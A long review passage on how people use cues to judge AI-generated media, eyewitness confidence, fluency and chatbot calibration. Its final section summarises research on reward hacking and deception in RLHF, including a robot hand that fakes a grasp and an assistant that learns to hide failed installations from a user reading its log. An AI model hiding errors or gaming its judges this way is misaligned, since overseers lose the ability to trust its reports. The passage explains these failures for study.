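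An average near chance fits either view, but a comparison within the study suggests that a lack of information was holding viewers back. Thirty of the videos appeared without sound in one survey and with sound in another, and accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when people could hear them. Viewers also did worse on videos that combined synthetic pictures with authentic sound (43.4%) than on videos in which both were synthetic (49%).

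The surveys left out captions, comments and any chance to look up where an item came from. They therefore measured what people can tell from an item's look and sound alone, which is the ability this view concerns. They did not measure how often people are fooled when they can check.

Later studies with newer generators have found somewhat better performance. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people 18 real videos and 18 made by Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. Viewers averaged 60% accuracy. Their accuracy depended on both the generator and the subject, and they often mistook clips of natural environments for AI-generated ones. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), people averaged 63.7% on images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, though one generator, FLUX.1-dev, was an outlier. The image generators were more advanced than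 those in most earlier studies, but accuracy was about the same, possibly because people had become better at spotting anomalies. If so, accuracy may not fall steadily even if the cues are short-lived, because viewers adapt too.

### Faces and cloned voices

Most experiments test only one medium, and each uses different people. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) gave 172 people aged 18 to 30 both a face task and a voice task in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*.

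The face task used 20 photographs of real people and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly. Firefly is a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Each face stayed on the screen for 2.75 seconds. In the voice task, participants heard 20 real speakers and 20 clones of other speakers. The clones came from an earlier study and were made with a tool from ElevenLabs. Participants could play each clip only once. Before each task, they studied eight labelled examples and did three practice trials with feedback, but got none after that.

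| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Real items called real | 73.6% | 56.5% |
| AI items called real | 42.7% | 48.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.79 |

People called real faces and voices "real" more often than AI ones, so there was no hyperrealism in either medium. Accuracy was above chance for both, though only slightly for voices. People who were good at judging faces were not noticeably better at judging voices (performance on one task explained about 2% of the variation in the other), although those who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices.

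That confidence helped somewhat to predict whether people were right about faces. Ivory and colleagues calculated how well each person's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where .5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average was .59 for faces and .48 for voices. The voice score was reliably below .5, which means people tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. A simpler comparison of averages found the opposite, with confidence very slightly higher when people were right about a voice (3.83 against 3.74). Both differences were so small that a listener's confidence was almost no guide to whether the answer was right.

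Voices are the better example of weak cues. In the study that supplied the clones, listeners had reached a d′ of 1.30 with generic AI voices, which don't copy a particular person. The d′ of 0.20 for the clones is much lower, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the listeners and procedures differed. The clones apparently lacked much of what made the generic voices recognisable.

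After each task, participants rated how much they had used eight attributes. For faces, only reliance on skin smoothness was associated with higher accuracy, and for voices, only reliance on breathing, such as breaths between words. People who relied more on inflection were more likely to call a voice human but no more accurate, which is a small example of the wrong-cues view.

These results are tentative. The research on lies shows that people are poor at reporting which cues they use, and these participants were summing up 40 decisions from memory. With 16 attributes tested against accuracy, about one significant result would be expected by chance. After a standard correction for multiple tests, neither skin smoothness nor breathing remains statistically significant, although skin smoothness comes close.

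### How general is AI hyperrealism?

Ivory and colleagues got the opposite result from Miller and colleagues, even though both teams used real photographs from the same Flickr collection. Ivory and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Miller's AI faces came from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN), while Ivory's came from Firefly, whose faces may be less typical. Second, Miller's faces and judges were all White, whereas Ivory's faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White, so hyperrealism might appear only when AI faces fit what a viewer is used to.

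Three other studies from 2026 help distinguish between these explanations. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people classified greyscale White faces, cropped to remove the hair, as real or AI-generated. The AI faces came from the website Generated Photos and the real ones from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. People were right about 64.9% of the AI faces and 64.7% of the real ones, with no response bias. Using White faces is therefore not enough to produce hyperrealism.

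In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) compared faces from ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs of real people, in two experiments with 68 and 101 participants. Most people took the AI faces for real, whether or not the faces were White. Each trial showed a pair of faces, which differed in race and gender in the first experiment and matched in the second. Matching them made the more polished look of the AI faces stand out, yet the second experiment produced significantly more hyperrealism with the same faces.

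But ChatGPT-4o doesn't always fool people. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 adults on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, mixed with real portraits from the Flickr collection. Participants scored 85.2% on average. Among those using phones, participants who said they had relied on texture scored about four percentage points higher than others, and those who said they had looked for a painting-like appearance scored about two points higher.

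| Study | AI faces | Real faces | AI faces called human more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2; White | Flickr photographs; White | Yes |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly; four ethnic groups | Flickr photographs; four ethnic groups | No |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos; White, cropped, greyscale | Chicago Face Database; White, cropped, greyscale | No |
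| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | Flickr photographs | No |
| Gauthier | ChatGPT-4o | Poor webcam photographs | Yes, and not only White faces |

No single factor in the table accounts for all five results. The generator matters, but the same generator produced opposite results for Gauthier and for Kim and Kim. The most likely reason is that people saw its faces alongside different kinds of photographs. A polished AI portrait may look more like most people's idea of a photograph than a bad webcam picture does, but it has no such advantage over a good photograph from Flickr. The two experiments differ in other ways too. Gauthier had ChatGPT-4o approximate the look of the webcam pictures, while Kim and Kim had it recreate particular Flickr portraits. Gauthier's results also come from a conference abstract that gives few figures.

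Newer generators are not always harder to detect, because a change of technology can bring cues back. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models produced less realistic faces than GANs, although people trusted the diffusion faces more.

A cue's validity depends on the mix of real and generated items, and can even change sign. In Miller's set, a memorable face was more likely to be real. In Ivory's, participants rated the AI faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale). If a viewer sees both kinds of AI face equally often and cannot tell which generator made them, memorability might be informative within each set but nearly useless overall. Experiments with one generator and one set of photographs can therefore make Re look higher than it is for someone scrolling through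 pictures from many sources.

Gauthier's results support the claim that cues are short-lived much better than the claim that they are weak. Most participants could tell the two kinds of face apart very well, but many attached the wrong label. Weak cues can't explain those errors. Participants had no way of knowing which label belonged to which kind in that particular set, and looking more carefully would not have helped.

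### Relying on records and technical checks

Hartwig and Bond propose creating stronger cues to make up for weak ones. They describe an experiment in which every suspect had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer revealed at the start that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, liars and honest suspects both had a plausible explanation, and observers couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer withheld the fingerprint evidence and asked whether the suspect had touched the briefcase, liars often denied it, contradicting the evidence.

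The equivalent for AI content is evidence that doesn't depend on how an item looks or sounds. *As Good as a Coin Toss* recommends provenance records, watermarks, cryptographic signatures and machine detection. A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record showing where a file came from, and software can later check whether anyone has altered it. A watermark is a pattern that a generator builds into its output so that software can find it. In the lens model, these methods add cues whose validity need not fall as generated images become more realistic.

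Watermarks and signed records work only where people use them. According to the study, such methods were either not robust enough or not yet widespread. As long as most genuine photographs have no signed record, a viewer can learn little from the lack of one, and someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator without a watermark.

Machine detection doesn't need the creator's cooperation, and AI models are now very good at it on some material. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 of the portraits from the earlier human study in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. The best models released by June 2026 did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Its d′ was 3.13, compared with about 2.4 for young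 adults, so the portraits must contain information that even good human judges don't use.

The models' verdicts were less dependable than their sensitivity suggested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, while people overall had almost no bias toward either answer. Across six runs with different labelled examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images, so a single verdict could change if someone asked again.

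Detectors also depend on cues that a new generator can remove. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the main risk as a detector that seems reliable on familiar generators but labels many images from a newer one as human-made. Provenance records avoid this problem because a valid signature does not depend on the generator's style, so the two methods are more useful together than either alone.

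## The view that surface cues are informative until they are contaminated

A cue can also work well for years and then stop working. People trust a confident speaker, a fluent explanation or a detailed account because these usually go with accuracy. On the third view, people misjudge when something breaks that link without their noticing. In the lens model, the cue's validity has fallen but its utilisation stays at the level people learned from experience. Contamination here means any influence that changes a cue, or the setting in which people read it, without changing the truth.

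If this view is right, people can keep using the surface cues they already use, but they need to see a cue before anything has altered it, or at least find out whether something has. Much of the evidence comes from eyewitness identification, because researchers can stage a crime and so know whether a witness picked the right person.

### Eyewitness confidence in a clean test

In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent, and says which of them, if any, committed the crime. Many American courts have come to distrust the witness's confidence in that answer. New Jersey's judges, for example, tell juries that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that this is true of the confidence a witness expresses in the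 courtroom, but not of the confidence they express when they first see a properly run lineup.

They call the proper conditions "pristine", and there are five. The lineup contains only one suspect, so a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler. The suspect doesn't stand out. Someone warns the witness that the offender may not be in the lineup. The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, so they can't reveal it. The witness states their confidence at the time of the choice.

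Wixted and Wells reanalysed experiments designed to meet these conditions, in which volunteers watched a mock crime and then saw a lineup with or without the culprit. For each level of confidence, they took the witnesses who had picked the suspect and calculated how many were right:

accuracy = guilty suspects chosen / (guilty suspects chosen + innocent suspects chosen)

The accuracy calculation excludes choices of fillers, because fillers are not prosecuted. Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells usually estimated how many times witnesses chose an innocent suspect by dividing the number of wrong choices in culprit-absent lineups by the number of people in the lineup. Guessing would give 50% accuracy if half of the lineups contained the culprit.

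Across 15 experiments, witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right 97.1% of the time, and at least 94.2% of the time in every experiment. Witnesses who were 0–20% confident were right 63.7% of the time. These figures leave out witnesses who chose a filler (a lineup member known to be innocent), which makes witnesses look more accurate. In one of these experiments, when choosing a filler counted as an error, the most confident witnesses were right only 84.9% of the time and the least confident 26.6%. The first measure is the one that matters to a jury, and the second shows how well witnesses know their own memories, but confidence is a strong cue on both.

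Earlier researchers were more pessimistic partly because they used correlations. In three older experiments that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only .37, yet accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest confidence level to 97.0% at the highest. The correlation can be low even when confidence matches accuracy exactly. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, and the other half say they are 80% sure and are right 80% of the time. The correlation is only about .22, because most of the variation in who is right is within each group.

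Police records also support this view, although nobody knows for certain who was guilty. In a study of 348 lineups in Houston, highly confident witnesses chose the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so if innocent suspects were chosen as often as any one filler, about three of the 72 suspects were innocent. Witnesses who chose the suspect were therefore right about 96% of the time. This estimate holds only if the lineups were fair. The researchers checked 30 of them by giving a description of the suspect to people who had not seen the crime, and these people picked him out about as often as expected by chance.

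How far to trust a confident witness also depends on how often lineups contain the culprit. The Houston researchers estimated that only 35% of lineups there did. The table shows what the pooled results would imply at different rates if witnesses otherwise behaved the same way.

| Lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at 90–100% confidence | Accuracy at 0–20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
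| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

Low rates are plausible in some places. Wixted and Wells cite a study of 306 lineups in Northern California in which a witness had identified someone. In 40% of these lineups, the police had no prior evidence against the suspect.

### Feedback after the choice

A witness's confidence is easy to change after they have picked someone. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed this in a 1998 experiment with 352 people, who watched a security video and then tried to pick out the gunman from a set of photographs. He wasn't in any of them, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some people that they had identified the actual suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and gave the rest no feedback.

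Afterwards, the witnesses reported how certain they had been when they made the choice. Those who had been told they were right remembered being more certain. They also reported a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of him, though all had seen the same video. Most witnesses denied that the feedback had affected their answers, but Wixted and Wells note that it influenced them as much as it influenced those who admitted it.

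Many later experiments found the same result. A 2014 meta-analysis, which according to Florida Tech covered 23 studies and 7,000 participants, found that a confirming comment raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. The effect on accurate witnesses is smaller, so feedback narrows the gap between the two groups. Suppose accurate witnesses start one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones, and a comment from the police raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by one standard deviation but accurate witnesses' by only half of one. A juror's ability to tell the two groups apart by confidence, measured as sensitivity (d′), would then fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

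Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton shows how this contamination can affect a real case. Thompson, who had been raped, looked at photographs of suspects for nearly five minutes before she said, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and at the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In a 2000 newspaper article, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident from the start.

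An officer can make a witness more confident without saying anything obvious. In an experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, the people running the lineups followed a script, but some of them believed they knew which person was the culprit. Witnesses who chose that person reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. All of the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. Jurors can hardly allow for an influence that neither the administrator nor the witness noticed. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can't exert this influence, and a recording of the witness's first statement preserves how confident the witness was at the time.

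### A lineup with one plausible face

Police can also spoil a good cue without changing the witness. In *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016), 8,925 people each watched one of four short videos of a crime whose culprit had a distinctive mark on his face. After eight minutes of other tasks, each person saw six photographs, with or without the culprit, and was told that he might not be there.

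The researchers compared four ways to deal with the mark on the suspect's face. They gave everyone else in the lineup a similar mark, blurred that part of every face, covered it with a black rectangle, or left the faces unchanged. When the faces were unchanged, only the suspect had the mark, whether he was the culprit or an innocent man whose mark resembled the culprit's.

| | Mark copied, blurred or covered | Only the suspect has the mark |
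|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who chose the culprit when he was present | 28–31% | 57% |
| Witnesses who chose the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent | about 9% (estimated) | 36% |

With the unfair lineups, witnesses were much more willing to choose the suspect, guilty or not, and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. If choosing the suspect counts as a "yes", d′ comes to about 0.8 for the fair lineups and 0.5 for the unfair ones. The response bias (c) fell from above 0.9, a strong reluctance to choose the suspect, to about 0.1. When the culprit was absent, about as many people rejected the unfair lineup as the fair ones (43% against 45–47%), so most of the people drawn to the suspect by the mark would otherwise have picked a filler.

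Colloff and colleagues explain this with a theory of how witnesses weigh features. A feature helps a witness tell the culprit from an innocent suspect only if the two differ in it. When everyone in a lineup has a scar, a witness can see that the scar doesn't help identify the culprit and looks at the rest of the face, but when only one man has it, the witness gives it a lot of weight.

Relying on the scar would be sensible in the street, where few people have one. But if police search for a man with a scar, their suspect will have one whether or not he is guilty. Because they already used the scar to select him, a witness who relies on it again adds almost no evidence. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison after police used a composite sketch to help find him and the victim then identified him. The sketch had led to him because he closely resembled the real attacker. Wixted and Wells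 recommend choosing lineup fillers who also match the sketch. A suspect found through a face-recognition search presents a similar problem.

Witnesses didn't lower their confidence to allow for the unfair lineup, so accuracy was lower at every level of confidence. Wixted and Wells put accuracy among the most confident witnesses at about 66% in the unfair condition and 86% in the fair ones. They found no obvious reason why even the fair lineups fell so far below the usual 95% or more. In another experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with biased ones.

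Contamination therefore weakens the cue but doesn't necessarily destroy it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary by Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund, who think it may be more useful for a jury to know how confident a witness was than whether the conditions were pristine. The results from biased lineups partly support their view, but a juror who hears "I'm certain" still needs to know about the lineup, because the error rate could be near zero or at least 20% depending on whether the lineup was biased.

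### Doubts about relying on early confidence

The strongest objections concern what happens outside the laboratory. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, agree that a witness's confidence in court is untrustworthy and that low confidence at the first lineup is a warning sign. But they reject the claim, which Wixted made to a New York jury in 2019, that high initial confidence outweighs everything else in a case.

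Wixted and Wells, citing a book by Brandon Garrett, say that in most cases where DNA tests cleared someone convicted after a misidentification, the witness had at first identified that person with low confidence. In their reply, Garrett and his co-authors say that his data don't show this. He had obtained trial records for 161 such cases. In 34 of them (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, they had earlier picked someone else or nobody, and in 15 they said they had never seen the attacker's face. At least one of these problems occurred in 91 cases (57%). A full recording of the identification existed in only four of the 161.

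The records can't show which side is right, because they mostly contain what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier confidence, and feedback distorts those memories. Some who remembered being sure may have hesitated at first, as Thompson did, and others may have been confidently wrong from the beginning.

Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that contamination can happen before the first lineup. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a shop clerk. While in hospital, the clerk sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a different assault, decides that he is the attacker, and later picks him out of a police lineup with high confidence. The lineup could meet all five conditions and still test the clerk's memory of the photograph. Of 703 exonerated people in a US register whose convictions rested partly on mistaken witnesses, 46% first became suspects because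 of something a witness remembered.

Confidence is also less informative for some witnesses than for others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in their mistakes, and confidence is a weaker guide for witnesses aged 40 or older. Nobody has interfered with these witnesses, so contamination doesn't explain the differences. An average accuracy of 97% can include people for whom confidence was never a very good cue.

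In *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*, Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus (2022) replied to a defence by Wixted and others. The experiments are good evidence that confidence is valid when the test is clean, but they don't show whether a particular test was clean, which is usually what is disputed in court.

### What jurors do with the evidence

Jurors could rely fairly safely on an eyewitness's confidence if they also paid attention to how the police obtained it. Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, report two studies, run with colleagues, that tested whether jurors do this. The mock jurors were 321 students and 129 people eligible for jury service. Each watched a 45-minute video of a liquor store robbery trial in which the main evidence was the victim's identification of the defendant.

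The researchers made 64 versions of the trial and varied ten facts. Some concerned the robbery, such as whether the robber had covered his hair or shown a gun. Others concerned the lineup, including whether the fillers resembled the robber and whether the police had told the victim that she could reject everyone. The tenth was whether she said she was 80% or 100% confident in her choice.

Across the combined group, only confidence affected the verdicts. When the victim was 100% confident, 51% of jurors convicted, compared with 37% when she was 80% confident. Jurors' average estimate of the chance that she was right was also higher, at 67% against 60%. The other facts made almost no difference, although jurors could recall the viewing conditions with over 90% accuracy and both lawyers had stressed them in their closing speeches. The 129 eligible jurors, however, convicted more often when the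 robber had shown a gun (46% against 30%), even though a visible weapon tends to worsen a witness's memory for the face.

Penrod and Cutler considered whether jurors ignore the conditions because they assume the witness has already allowed for them. To test this, they asked jurors how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances. The victim's confidence rightly no longer affected the answers, but no other factor did either. The jurors apparently didn't know how to interpret the conditions, or didn't think to consider them.

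Later reanalyses have made it less clear that the jurors gave confidence too much weight. This seemed obvious in 1989, because a review of 35 tests had found an average correlation of only .25 between confidence and accuracy. The jurors' more serious mistake was to ignore the fairness of the lineup, which determines how informative a witness's confidence is. The wrong-cues view partly describes this mistake, but here the neglected cues concern the reliability of another cue. In a further experiment, jurors who heard an expert on eyewitness memory took more account of the conditions and relied less on confidence. Instructions from the judge had no such benefit.

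Detail influences jurors too. In *Trivial persuasion in the courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a robbery and murder trial and varied how much minor detail the eyewitnesses gave. The detail affected judgements of guilt even when it was unrelated to the culprit, apparently because jurors took it as a sign of a good memory.

The contamination view is weaker for detail than for confidence. In an experiment by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe (1981), people who had seen a staged theft tried to identify the thief and answered questions about the surroundings. Those who picked the right person remembered less about the surroundings than those who picked an innocent one, perhaps because they had been looking at the thief's face. Memory for detail was a misleading sign of memory for the face even though nobody had tampered with the testimony, so jurors who trusted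 it were relying on the wrong cue.

### Fluency and judged truth

Fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and people tend to believe information they take in easily. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated this in 1977 by asking students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students' belief in statements that appeared in every session grew over time, whether the statements were true or false, while their ratings of new statements stayed about the same. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect of repetition at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

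Repetition might persuade people for other reasons, for instance because they think they have read the claim in a second source. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by changing only the colour of the print. People were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the print stood out from the background than when it was hard to read. The colour of the print has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so fluency was uninformative here.

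Familiarity may be quite informative outside the laboratory. Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that if most of the statements people meet are true, a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. A question also usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose ten people tell a visitor the name of a country's capital, and six are right while the other four each make a different mistake. The visitor hears the true answer six times and each false one only once, so going by familiarity would give the right answer.

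The argument depends on the informants being independent. If one person repeats the same mistake six times, the mistake will feel as familiar as the truth did. An advertiser or propagandist can arrange such repetition, and a language model can produce a smooth version of a false claim as easily as of a true one.

People can learn to interpret fluency differently when it no longer goes with truth. In an experiment by Unkelbach (2007), participants first judged a set of statements with feedback, and the easy-to-read ones were mostly false. They then tended to judge new easy-to-read statements false. This is good evidence that people trust fluency at least partly because they have learned that it usually goes with truth. But the participants had feedback, which readers of AI-generated text rarely get. Knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that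 repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

### Do AI models have an equivalent of an expert's tone?

A patient who knows no medicine can still learn something from whether a doctor answers crisply or hesitates. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether similar cues could help people supervise AI models that know more than they do. One open question is whether models give off signals like the tone, confidence and crispness by which lay people judge experts. The agenda suggests that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might help to find them.

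An expert's manner is probably informative because it is hard to keep up without knowledge, and because experts who are often confidently wrong lose their reputations. A language model can write in an assured tone about any subject just as easily. Whether that tone is a valid cue is a separate question from how it affects readers, and the most direct way to test its validity is to measure the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can take the confidence from the probability the model assigns to an answer, or ask the model to state a figure.

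Early results suggested that when a model has only learned to predict text, its probabilities are a good guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. Post-training had made the probabilities a worse guide to the truth, much as a police officer's remark makes a witness's confidence less reliable.

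Some of the information remained. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues found that, for several models trained with human feedback, the confidence the models stated when asked was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. This limits the comparison with eyewitnesses, whose later statements are usually the contaminated ones.

A chatbot's stated confidence is still an imperfect guide to its accuracy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues compared chatbots with people on five tasks, including trivia questions and predictions of American football results. The chatbots' confidence tracked their accuracy about as well as people's did, or slightly better, and both groups were overconfident. But people adjusted their estimates after seeing how they had done, and the chatbots often failed to.

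One cause is what post-training rewards. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, presented in 2025, that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Automatic checks of correctness avoid that preference, but if they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, they don't penalize a model for sounding certain when it guesses.

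Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared distance between q and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it always claims certainty, but only 0.24 if it says 60%. In their experiments, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while adding the penalty greatly improved it at almost no cost in accuracy.

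Post-training can therefore make a model's stated confidence less reliable or restore its reliability, depending on what the training rewards. A user who sees "90% sure" can't tell which kind of training produced it, just as a juror can't tell from a witness's manner whether the police said anything to the witness after the lineup.

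## The view that a trained model will produce whatever its judges reward

On the fourth view, judges make their own cues less reliable once their approval decides what a model learns to produce. If training rewards a confident tone, for example, that tone becomes a weaker sign of a right answer, and Re falls. In the lineup cases, by contrast, something other than the judge made the cue less reliable, such as an officer's remark or a badly chosen set of faces.

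The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a software company that pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. Developers can earn the money by fixing faults or by writing programs that fail without an error message. The dashboard improves either way, and the manager can no longer see the faults that remain. Wentworth thinks RLHF similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to notice. He mentions a robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball and so appear to be holding it.

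The deception can arise without anyone intending it. A program that tries many movements and keeps the ones people approve of will keep the hovering hand if those people can't tell it from a real grip.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the answer's quality plus a surface cue, such as polish, that is unrelated to quality. Both follow a normal curve. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the cue has a standard deviation of k. The highest of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the score is √(1 + k²). Quality contributes 1/(1 + k²) of the variation in the score and receives the same share of the gain, so

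gain in quality = 1.77 / √(1 + k²)

gain in the cue = 1.77k² / √(1 + k²)

| Spread of the cue (k) | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (quality alone) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 5.0 |

The judge weights a point of polish and a point of quality equally in every row. In the last row, polish still accounts for 90% of the gain because the answers differ more in polish than in quality. Selection mostly changes whatever varies most, which for a language model tends to be whatever is easiest to vary. A model can add headings and a firm tone to any answer, but only a diagnosis that it has learned.

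Quality still rises in every row, so the example shows that answers improve less than their scores suggest, not that selection makes them worse.

Suppose we change the example so that polish starts out as a fairly good sign of quality, with a correlation of .5 and the same spread. Among the winning answers, the correlation falls to about −.06, because a mediocre answer wins only if it is very polished, while an excellent one can win without much polish. The winners are still better than average, but someone who sees only them can learn almost nothing about quality from polish.

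RLHF can go much further than picking one answer in 16, because it adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become normal. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser that extracts all the available reward. The harm this does depends partly on how often the judge's scores contain extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same set-up in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), where a measure equals the true goal plus an unrelated discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. In the example with equal spreads, it falls from .71 among all answers to about .48 among the winners.

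The result is worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. The correlation can then become negative, and choosing more strictly makes the outcome worse. A heavy tail could arise if an answer occasionally fools the judge completely and outscores every honest one, for instance by citing an invented court ruling that seems to settle the question.

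Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar conclusion about RLHF with its usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Relaxing the penalty can keep making the model more useful if errors in the reward are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high score while being no more useful than before training. The researchers found that errors seemed to be light-tailed in the reward models they tested, which favours the milder version of the argument. They warn that future sources of reward may differ.

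These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and includes a case in which the worst outputs have the largest discrepancies, so the worst output gets the highest score.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge who isn't swayed by polish can still reward the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who interpret what they see sensibly but don't see everything, such as a user who reads an AI agent's log without watching it work.

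In their main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5. The assistant can also try to install CUDA with error messages switched off. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points, because the user dislikes not being told. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

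If only the driver appears in the log, the judge can't tell whether the assistant stopped there (1 point in total) or hid a failure (−5). A judge who thinks these equally likely will rate the log at −2. A failure that the assistant reports openly totals −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the real total by one point but raises the rating by two.

| What the assistant does | True value on average | Judge's rating on average |
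|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on these ratings will teach the assistant to hide errors. Reporting errors earns the higher rating only if, when a log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge is more than 83% sure that the assistant hid a failure. Judges who found out what had happened might well become that suspicious, but their beliefs stay fixed in the analysis.

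Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up something of value to avoid being underrated. In their example, a software package installs without leaving a message in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces a record the user would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success, detailed logging lowers the true value by half a point on average. But if the judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, detailed logging raises the rating by 1.75 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Making judges more suspicious is therefore not a complete remedy for hidden errors, because it also encourages assistants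 to waste effort showing their work.

They prove that if training on such ratings leads to worse behaviour than the best available, at least one of these two failures must be present. A rating equals the true value plus any overestimate by the judge, minus any underestimate. The best-rated behaviour has a higher rating but a lower true value than the truly best behaviour, so the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

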